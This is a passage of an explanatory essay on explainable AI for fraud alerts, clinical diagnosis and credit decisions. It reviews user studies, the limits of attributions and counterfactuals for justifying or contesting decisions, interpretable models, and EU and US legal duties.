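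The audit also tested whether technical scores for explanations, including the deletion tests from the section on checking attributions, predicted how people would respond. None of the scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. They also found the last formulation in the table confusing, even though it put most of the weight on a few features, which designers often assume makes an explanation easier to read. Across the whole experiment, more concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence.

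A bank therefore can't use technical scores to choose the most helpful explanation, though the scores may still show whether an attribution reflects the model. The audit tested whether the scores predict clarity and confidence, but not whether they predict better decisions. Accuracy hardly varied between formulations, so there was little variation to predict.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason to look for it. But showing that it occurred would require evidence that explanations made people follow wrong recommendations more often, and the reported results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

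### Explanations of a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first diagnosed two patients without a model. For six more, all of them saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half also saw explanations.

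Three of those six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray. For the biased model, they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

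| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so some benefit remains possible. The bias did most of its harm by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions patients didn't have.

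Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the faulty explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. To benefit from one, a clinician has to understand what a heatmap represents, see that the bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and make the diagnosis without it. The study doesn't show which of these steps the clinicians failed at. Their median age was 34, and they took part through an online survey. More experienced doctors at a bedside might do better.

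A fraud analyst who saw the customer's age near the top of an attribution would face the same problem, because she couldn't judge from a single alert whether the model was wrong to use age.

### Sepsis treatment

Questions about fraud and pneumonia have a correct answer that someone may eventually learn, but the question of how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often doesn't. Two studies from 2023 used versions of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

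In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real records. The clinicians treated the first patient without the system. They saw its recommendation for the second, its recommendation and a SHAP chart for the third, and a chart comparing five possible treatments for the fourth.

The SHAP chart raised the average rating of the system's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the recommendation alone, but it didn't change how often the clinicians chose the recommended treatment. They chose it about 42 per cent of the time in all three conditions with the system. Without seeing the recommendation, they would have chosen the same treatment in about 33 per cent of cases. The fixed order may have affected the ratings, because the clinicians were more familiar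 with the system by the time they saw the charts.

The SHAP chart also didn't show why the AI Clinician recommended one treatment over another, which the clinicians needed to know. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the treatment it estimates would work best for the group. The chart showed only which measurements had put the patient in her group. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation.

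The recordings showed four patterns of use that the agreement figures did not show. Seven clinicians ignored the system throughout, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or start with one treatment and keep the other for later. A fraud analyst does much the same when she holds a transfer and phones the customer before deciding on a full block, and a trial that records only "followed" or "overrode" can't properly capture her decision.

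Since nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, the study can't show whether 42 per cent agreement was too much or too little. The researchers also picked cases in which the system's advice differed from common practice, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary cases.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changed the doses prescribed by 86 intensive-care doctors, each for 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI system's suggestion, or its suggestion with an explanation listing important features. Compared with prescriptions made without advice, the average fluid dose shifted by 90 millilitres an hour when doctors saw the suggestion alone and by 85 when they also saw the explanation. The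 shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the explanation.

Doctors who found the explanations useful were no more likely to prescribe close to the suggested doses. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that doctors' ratings validly measure whether an explanation works. Their own measure, the shift towards the suggested dose, is also limited, because a larger shift is good only if the suggested dose is good. An explanation that persuaded doctors to reject bad doses and accept good ones could leave the average shift unchanged.

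*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' decisions with an estimate of the best treatment. In the experiment, 228 critical care physicians made six difficult decisions with advice from an imperfect system. Always following the system's simple recommendations would have led to the best treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who received those recommendations chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, so they must have overridden much of the bad advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9 per cent of the time.

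The researchers think the recommendations helped by making physicians reconsider their first assessment. If so, even a wrong recommendation can be useful, and a low rate of agreement can be a good sign. The reported comparisons are only between kinds of advice, so they don't show how the physicians would have done without any, or isolate the effect of attributions. The X-ray study gave the impression that clinicians can't cope with a poor model, but many of these physicians, who were specialists deciding cases in their own field, coped with one.

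### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

People often like counterfactuals. The imaging review describes a well-designed experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation for a model's reading of medical images. One was a counterfactual image, altered so that the model would give a different diagnosis. The others were LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, which mark the regions important to the model's diagnosis. People who saw counterfactuals understood the model better, trusted it more and were more satisfied. None of the participants were medical experts, though, and greater trust or satisfaction doesn't mean that someone would make better diagnoses.

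Understanding a model better is useful, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. An analyst who reads that a 500-euro transfer would have scored 0.44 can predict the bank model's scores more accurately, but she still doesn't know whether the customer sent the 1,800 euros. Users can also like an explanation without understanding the model any better. In Gajcin's study, they rated semifactuals highly but didn't learn more about the agent.

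Among these tests with experts, the chart of five treatments in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study comes closest to a contrastive explanation. It showed why the system recommended one treatment over another by giving the estimated value of each, along with how often other clinicians had chosen it. Several clinicians said that comparing outcomes was especially helpful, and one changed her mind and gave fluids because of the chart. But clinicians did not rate the chart as significantly more useful than the plain recommendation, and overall agreement stayed the same. They also rated these cases as harder than those they had treated without the system, perhaps because the chart gave them more to consider.

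In the 2026 audit, attributions that used counterfactuals as the baseline raised confidence by about 50% in terms of odds but did not change accuracy. These were still bar charts of attributions, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a sentence such as "the model would have raised no alert for a transfer of 500 euros". A bank that wants to know whether such sentences help its analysts has to test them directly, using recommendations that are sometimes wrong.

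### Where explanations have helped

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has its main result in its title, but its participants judged cases in an online survey, and all the advice they saw was correct. The experiment therefore covered only the column of right recommendations in the earlier table. Explanation A, which makes people follow nearly every recommendation, would have done very well on this test.

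Explanations may help non-experts more than experts. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which advice with explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. The explanations may point out things that specialists already see but non-specialists might miss.

Wrong advice with an explanation can also occasionally help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, their first judgement and the model's prediction were both wrong, but seeing the explanation led them to the right answer. The researchers suggest that the explanation made people reflect on their own reasoning, which resembles the account of the sepsis physicians in 2026. A test that counts only agreement would not detect this benefit.

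Explanations may also have helped slightly in the X-ray study, where accuracy rose by 4.4 points when the standard model came with explanations and by 2.9 points when it didn't. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the 1.5-point difference may be due to chance.

### Testing event attributions at the bank

The three fraud studies used models with a fixed list of features, so their results don't settle whether TimeSHAP helps. Unlike a list of features, TimeSHAP could direct a hurried analyst to an old event she would have missed, which would teach her something about the account as well as the model. There is much less to gain when the suspicious events are already at the top of the screen.

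The bank could test this by assigning alerts at random to three arms: the score alone, the score with TimeSHAP's events highlighted, and the score with random events highlighted. The third arm would show whether highlighting helps only because it makes analysts look at the history again. The bank should decide before the test to compare alerts whose evidence is recent with those whose evidence is older. It should also let analysts phone the customer or hold a transfer, as they normally can.

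A trial should also keep the normal share of false alarms. In the background example, the model flagged 80 fraudulent transactions and 890 legitimate ones. If an explanation made analysts 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation to block, they would stop 8 more frauds and block 89 more legitimate transactions. In a trial where half the alerts were real fraud, the same explanation would appear to do no harm, because analysts would block as many extra fraudulent transactions as legitimate ones.

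## Why an explanation of the model may not justify the decision

Even if explanations rarely make experts more accurate, they might still help an expert defend a decision. Suppose the analyst blocks the account and the customer complains. She could show him the exact attributions for the three events, but he could accept all three and still ask why she was right to block him.

### From the score to the decision

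An attribution describes what moved the model's score. To justify the block, the analyst has to show that her evidence made theft likely enough to warrant it under the rules that applied to her. The attribution can be accurate even if her evidence didn't meet that standard, so it doesn't justify the block.

Suppose no thief was involved. The customer bought a new phone, reset a password he had forgotten and paid a deposit to his landlord. The bank's log would contain the same three events:

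| | A thief took over the account | The customer did everything himself |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attribution to the password change | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Score if the transfer had been 500 euros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Right outcome | Block | Release |

Any explanation method that uses only the model and the history gives the same explanation in both columns, because its inputs are the same. Someone who already knows the history and how the model responds to it learns nothing from the explanation about whether a theft took place.

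An attribution can lead a busy analyst to a password change she had overlooked in the history, and so give her a better reason for the block. But her evidence is then the password change itself, together with what she knows about thieves. That evidence would have supported the block just as well if she had noticed the change unaided.

A large attribution can also go to a feature that is not evidence of theft. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reports that popular methods systematically give importance to features unrelated to the outcome. A model may use such a feature to interpret another one. For example, if thieves tend to log in at night and the bank records every login in the bank's time zone, the model needs the customer's time zone to work out the local hour. The customer's time zone may then get a large attribution even if thieves target every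 time zone equally.

To get from the history to the block, the analyst needs to know how likely theft is and how likely it has to be. Suppose the bank has checked that 85 in every 100 accounts with this score were stolen. Releasing a stolen account loses 1,800 euros, and blocking an honest customer costs the bank 200 euros. If $p$ is the probability of theft, blocking is cheaper when

$$1800\,p > 200\,(1-p),$$

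which means when $p$ is above 0.10. At 0.85 she should block. Now suppose she calls the number that was on file before the password change, and the person who answers confirms the transfer. If 90 per cent of honest customers would pass this check, but only 1 per cent of thieves, the odds of theft drop from 85:15 to 0.85:13.5, a probability of about 6 per cent. Releasing the account is now cheaper, although the score and its attributions are the same as before the call.

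A decision may also have to meet standards other than cost. The bank may have promised to call customers before blocking them, or its rules may forbid the use of age. An attribution can help with a rule against using a feature, because evidence that the model responded to that feature is a reason not to rely on its score. An attribution can undermine a justification in this way more easily than it can supply one.

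### What an explanation can prove about an error

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the customer can't use common explanation methods to prove that the bank was wrong. At most, these methods can prove that the model makes an error somewhere near his case.

The three researchers, who work in Munich and Tübingen, judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For the fraud alert, let $y$ be 1 if the account was really stolen and 0 if it wasn't. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of theft given the history $x$, $\hat p(x)$ the model's estimate of it, and $\tau$ the threshold. Three decisions can then differ:

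$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=1\ \text{if}\ p(x)>\tau,\qquad \hat d(x)=1\ \text{if}\ \hat p(x)>\tau$$

The bank's actual output is $\hat d$. Freiesleben and colleagues call it normatively correct if it matches the facts, $d^*$, and epistemically correct if it matches what the history warrants, $d$. An alert about an honest customer is always normatively incorrect, but it can still be epistemically correct if more than half of all accounts with such a history were stolen.

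An explanation shows only how the model behaves, so the customer has to compare that behavior with an expectation of how a good model would behave. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three of these expectations and generously assume that each is right.

Very similar cases should get the same output, and a counterfactual can test whether they do. Suppose the model gives an alert when a customer transfers 600 euros, but would not have given one if he had transferred 550 euros and his history were otherwise the same. If a difference of 50 euros shouldn't matter, one of the two outputs is wrong. But the mistake may be the missing alert at 550 euros, so the customer has proved that there is an error near his case, but not that his own alert was wrong.

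Another is that changing a feature in one direction should never move the score the wrong way. For example, a larger transfer should never make theft look less likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's local linear model gives the amount a negative weight, some nearby score must be inaccurate. The proof assumes that LIME varies the features independently and that the linear model's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of its term for the amount. Even so, every nearby alert could be right. A score of 0.85 is inaccurate if the true probability is 0.70, but both are above 0.50.

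The remaining expectation is that certain facts are a sufficient reason for an output. The customer might hold that a recent identity check at a branch is sufficient for no alert. Anchors, which looks for rules under which the output hardly ever changes, might find that 95 per cent of nearby cases with a new device after a password change lead to an alert. If more than 5 per cent of all nearby cases fit both this rule and the customer's reason, the model must be wrong by the customer's standard about at least one of them, though again this may not be the customer's own case.

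The theorems state what explanations can prove. The claim that they can't prove more rests on counterexamples in which an explanation conflicts with a correct expectation even though the decision being explained is right. The theorems also don't cover TimeSHAP. In a footnote, Freiesleben and colleagues dismiss Shapley values with a counterfactual baseline because these depend on the model's scores for inputs far from the case, and they expect other methods to fare no better. The two columns of the table above already illustrate the point for TimeSHAP. In practice the customer is in an even weaker position, because his expectations may be wrong. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise very similar.

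### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong. If the customer shows that he changed his password 24 hours before the transfer, not 3, the bank can run the model on the corrected history. The score is then 0.58, so the alert stands. If he had only logged in as usual and the bank had logged someone else's password change on his account, the corrected score would be 0.15 and the alert would have no basis. The earlier counterfactual tests used the same runs, but here the changed history is the true one. The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected history, which a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny.

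Equally good models can also disagree about a decision. The bank could have used a different random seed or slightly different settings and trained a model that did just as well on test data. Suppose it trains 20 such models, and 14 give an alert for this account while 6 don't. Whichever output the account's history warrants, at least 30 per cent of these models are wrong about it. That figure describes models drawn at random, so it isn't the chance that the bank's own alert was wrong, and it matters less if the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it uses. If all 20 models agreed, the bank would have a better answer to the complaint, though they could all be making the same mistake.

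Finally, the customer can offer facts that the model never received, such as a receipt for the new phone. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information does not increase errors on average, as long as the probabilities are right both with and without it. Their proof gives false alarms and missed thefts equal weight, which suits the bank's threshold of 0.50. For other thresholds, the errors have to be weighted by the harm they cause. A single new fact can still mislead the bank, for example if a thief has also taken over the customer's phone number.

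In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) also find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own input changes on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar recommendation. A bank would have to restrict such queries so that thieves couldn't learn from them.

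### Relying on a track record

The analyst may not need an explanation if the model has proved reliable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites Durán and Jongsma for the view that information about a system's reliability can help doctors justify accepting or overriding its outputs, even if nobody can explain how the system works.

Developers establish reliability by measuring a model's errors on cases that it didn't see in training. According to Huang and Grote, this works if the test set is large enough and future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. It doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. At the bank, a record of 85 thefts in every 100 accounts with this score would be a good reason to hold the transfer while the analyst makes a call.

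Thieves change their methods, so a good test result can go out of date. Explanations might reveal such a change, for instance if attributions shifted towards a feature that used to matter little. But Huang and Grote also cite researchers who think other safeguards are more efficient, such as preparing the data better and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

A more basic objection is that a track record describes a group, while a complaint concerns one member of it. Fifteen of the 100 customers are honest, but the record supports the alerts about them as well as it supports the other 85. If a customer can prove that he made the transfer, the bank does not answer him by repeating the 85 per cent figure. Huang and Grote therefore separate whether an institution may use a model at all, which depends on its overall record, from a challenge to a single decision. The burden of proof also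 differs, because developers have to show that the model is reliable, while the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it.

Opaque credit scores also make it harder for the lender to tell whether a particular score is wrong and to override it, according to a white paper by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt.

The track record is still useful despite this objection. If the analyst knows nothing else about the account, 85 per cent is a good reason to act, and the block can be justified even if the customer turns out to be honest. Once the customer offers evidence of his own, the bank has to weigh that evidence and can't use the figure as a substitute for doing so.

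### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. Her core argument, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, is that an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore depart from the model somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where.

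The surrogate tree is a good example, since it gave no alert for a day-old password change but the network did. Her argument is weaker against other explanations. The statement that the bank's model gives a 500-euro transfer a score of 0.44 is exactly true but incomplete, and problems arise when a reader guesses at the rest.

Some of the best evidence for distrusting post-hoc explanations comes from a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and co-authors, which Hatherley and colleagues describe. Explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so a convincing explanation can't be evidence that a model has good reasons for its output. In later work, Adebayo and others found that explanations may also fail to reveal that a model relies on an accidental pattern in its data. *SIDEs* (2024) cites further studies in which leading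 methods were unreliable or disagreed with one another. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), theoretical guarantees for explanations of single outputs exist only for simple models, which need explaining least.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that developers can check explanations, for instance by comparing several explanation methods or repeating an explanation on different models trained on the same data. These checks can expose a bad explanation, but as with the tests of TimeSHAP, agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct when the methods share an assumption.

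Following Rudin's advice also requires an interpretable model that is accurate enough. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models can be less accurate than black boxes, though the gap depends on the task. On the coal-mine data described earlier, a set of readable rules was almost as accurate as the original model. A bank has to train both kinds of model and compare their errors. If the network caught 80 of 100 frauds and a readable model caught 70 with the same number of false alarms, choosing the readable model would mean that ten more customers lost money.

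An interpretable model doesn't justify its output either. The fraud tree from the section on counterfactuals would also raise an alert about the honest customer with the new phone. With the tree, though, he can see the actual rule, so he or an auditor can ask why the cutoff is 24 hours and what evidence the bank has for it.

### A defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues answer several objections to post-hoc explanations, including that they only approximate the model. They reply that doctors' explanations also often fail to match the mental process behind a judgement, yet people rely on them, and that scientific models are useful even though they simplify. This is a good reply to the claim that an approximate explanation must be useless. It is less convincing about justification, because a colleague can question a doctor further, and the doctor can change her mind when she learns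 something new.

Critics also say that such explanations give no real understanding. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to changes in its input. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions can better judge how much weight to give the output. The impossibility theorem for attributions limits how much attributions can help with these predictions when the model is flexible, and a doctor who can run the model on the changed input can see the new output without predicting it.

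In a 2024 study of chest X-rays by Senoner and co-authors, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model's prediction and a heatmap than with the prediction alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to override wrong ones. Most of the trials in the previous section found no such gain in accuracy. Perhaps a heatmap helps when it marks a spot the radiologist can examine herself, whereas a bar chart of attributions gives a fraud analyst less to check.

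Hatherley and colleagues accept that explaining an output doesn't show that it is true, but they argue that an explanation can still be part of a doctor's evidence, especially alongside what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations. These describe who built the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, its training data and the cases it handles badly.

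Most of the justification in such a package comes from the other information, but the attribution can show which part of that information applies to the alert. Suppose the bank's tests found many false alarms among alerts that depended mainly on a new device. If the attribution to the device were large, the analyst would know that this alert might be one of them. In the worked case, the login from the new device contributed only 0.042, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect this kind of false alarm.

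They also observe that a good justification doesn't have to be a person's real motive. A manager may turn down an upgrade because he fears for his own role but say there is no money for it. If there really is no money, the refusal is justified. But the stated reason is a poor guide to his behaviour, since he would also refuse if money became available. An analyst who blocked the account only because the score was high, and found a persuasive attribution the next day, is in a similar position. The bank might cite what the attribution led her to find as a reason to keep the block, but that wouldn't show that she had decided carefully.

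Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard than people on overconfidence and bias, because people's explanations have the same faults. They suggest making doctors form their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before seeing a recommendation. Unlike a human explanation, though, a single faulty method can repeat the same distortion in thousands of cases. Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that post-hoc explanations are enough, and they also call for training, careful introduction of new systems and monitoring after release.

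### Who chooses the explanation

This defence works best when everyone involved wants the same thing, as doctors and the developers of a diagnostic system mostly do. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is about cases where interests conflict. For example, a bank that refuses a loan has to explain why to an applicant who may use the explanation against it, so the bank has a motive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

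The provider of an explanation can choose among many, because a complicated model contains no single true reason for its output. Bordt and colleagues list four things the provider controls: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the boundary between the model's outputs, and the data it compares the case with. In one demonstration, they applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest.

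The bank in the worked case could do this without using false numbers. Suppose the analyst releases the account, a thief takes the money, and the customer blames the bank's weak procedure for resetting passwords. With average events as the baseline, the transfer has the largest attribution, and the bank can present the amount as the main warning sign. The customer's lawyer would prefer the reference customer as the baseline, because the password change then gets by far the largest share. Both sets of figures are exact, and the two sides could also choose between true counterfactuals, one about a smaller transfer and one about the password.

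Researchers have shown that people can also deliberately make explanation methods give misleading results, for example to make an unfair model look fair. A harmless-looking attribution from someone with an interest in the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the model's outputs. An examiner with enough access to do more should test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. This seems right for an auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates. But attributions are still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model responded to in one case, provided she computes them herself with several baselines.

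Bordt and colleagues also point out that people have more reason to explain honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. A fraud analyst sees the model's explanations every day and may notice when they mislead her, whereas a customer may see only one. The bank can limit its discretion by fixing the method, baseline and settings before any dispute arises, but it could still choose ones that tend to favour it. The analyst has an interest too, because after a bad release she could look for settings that make the history seem harmless.

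### Building the reasons into the decision

Another way to limit this freedom is to write down the reasons before the case arises and let them determine the output. An interpretable sequence model could do this with a short list of patterns:

| Pattern in the history | Points |
|---|---|
| Transfer of over 500 euros within 24 hours after a password change | 3 |
| Login from a new device after a password change | 2 |
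| Identity check at a branch after the latest password change | −4 |

The worked case scores 5 points, and an alert is triggered at 4 or more. An identity check after the password change would lower the score to 1. Unlike the surrogate tree, the list takes account of the order of events. The points are the model's actual calculation, so nobody has to estimate attributions. However, someone has to choose the patterns or find them in data, and the recurrent network may detect patterns that the list lacks. Readable rules did well on the coal-mine data, but those data were regular sensor signals, so the result is little help in judging how such a list would do on long account histories.

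When written rules exist, software can derive the decision from them. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions. It marks each one as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision. If a condition is unresolved, the solver looks for a value that would make the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists that value as an assumption. A related solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

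The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model decides directly:

| Measure | VERDICT | Language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 552 patient-trial pairs, using GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 87.9% (best system) |
| Decisions that follow the stated policy for missing data | 100%, given correct inputs | 71–81% |
| Rejections reversed after the stated reasons no longer hold | 100%, given correct inputs | 27–65% |

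The last row reports a test in which the researchers edited patients' records so that the reasons a system had given for a rejection no longer applied, and then ran the system again. Even the best of the language models still rejected 35 per cent of these patients, so the stated reasons often can't have determined the decision. In a blind comparison of 16 cases, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to one rival's 13 times, with three ties. In the comparison with another rival, the clinician preferred VERDICT's 11 times and the rival's three times.

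The two figures of 100 per cent are mathematical guarantees about the formal version of a case, but the language model can still get the translation wrong. On a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT disagreed with the official labels 59 times, 31 times because of missing information and 10 times because of translation errors. The patient records were synthetic, and a panel of language models labelled the first set, with a clinician checking a sample. The clinician also judged only about 80 per cent of the edits to the records valid, so the range of 27 to 65 per cent is approximate.

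The approach suits clinical trials because their written criteria define who is eligible. No such definition would let the bank determine from its log whether an account is stolen. The bank could, however, write rules for how an analyst handles an alert. One rule might require her to hold any transfer with a score above 0.50 until she has called the number on file, and to release it if the customer confirms it. The reasons for her decision would then be the rule and the facts it mentions, including the network's score. A solver could prove that she followed the rule, but to defend the rule itself, the bank would still need error rates and costs like those in the calculation at the start of this section.

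Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes building in probabilities as well as rules. He argues that Rudin's choice between an interpretable model and a black box no longer exists in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. In his design, language models read the case and word the answer, but the reasoning is carried out by a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities for how each depends on others. The calculation with the telephone call is a very small Bayesian network, in which theft affects both the score and the chance that the customer confirms the transfer. A critic could dispute a specific number in it, such as the 1 per cent chance that a thief would pass the check.

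Leonelli's design is a proposal without test results. He leaves open how to translate ordinary language reliably into the network's variables, turn a language model's output into usable probabilities, and decide when the system should stop asking the language model for clarification. The bank's fraud model isn't a language model, so Rudin's choice is still open to the bank.

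## Writing a decision record that meets legal duties

A bank may have to account for the same decision to several people, and what the law requires it to tell each of them can differ. A customer may ask how the bank used his data and why it acted. A banking supervisor is more interested in whether the bank tests its models and controls how employees use them.

### What a customer can demand in the EU

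In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk using an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

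In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the credit agency had to explain to CK the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is effectively a counterfactual, but the Court left the national judges to decide whether it would be enough in her case.

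The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation on that ground alone. The company has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A bank that fears an explanation would show thieves how to stay under its alert threshold could also try submitting the information to the authority or a court.

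These rights apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but in the worked case an analyst decides. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already read this condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That case was about a score passed from one company to another, so it is less clear whether its reasoning covers a bank's own analyst who accepts nearly every alert. Even if it doesn't, the customer can still ask for the personal data the bank holds about him and have mistakes corrected.

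EU payment law fits the fraud case more closely. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank that blocks a payment instrument has to tell the customer and give its reasons, unless doing so would compromise security. The directive doesn't require any particular kind of explanation.

Loan applicants have further rights. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires a comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that only the directive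 applies to credit scoring, because Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right. Other researchers still analyse loan decisions under Article 86, so the question isn't settled.

### What the AI Act requires of banks and suppliers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to reading the output. TimeSHAP could serve as such a tool, but supplying it would meet only part of the duty.

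Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the organisation must also tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them.

Annex III includes credit scoring but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Articles 14, 26 and 86 therefore don't apply to the bank's fraud model, although they would be relevant if the bank used a similar model for loans. Article 86 also doesn't cover a diagnostic system that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

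An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. The date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lender should check the amended text before assuming that it is postponed too.

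### Reasons and supervision in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down, as the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes. The review found it unclear whether particular explanation methods satisfy the letter of the law.

Under the first act's rules, a lender has to name the specific main reasons for a refusal, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. These two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary allows other methods, but it was written for traditional points-based scorecards and doesn't settle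 whether Shapley values from a neural network would be acceptable. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rules don't require attribution sizes or counterfactuals. Holding a suspicious transfer isn't a refusal of credit, so these rules wouldn't normally apply to the worked case.

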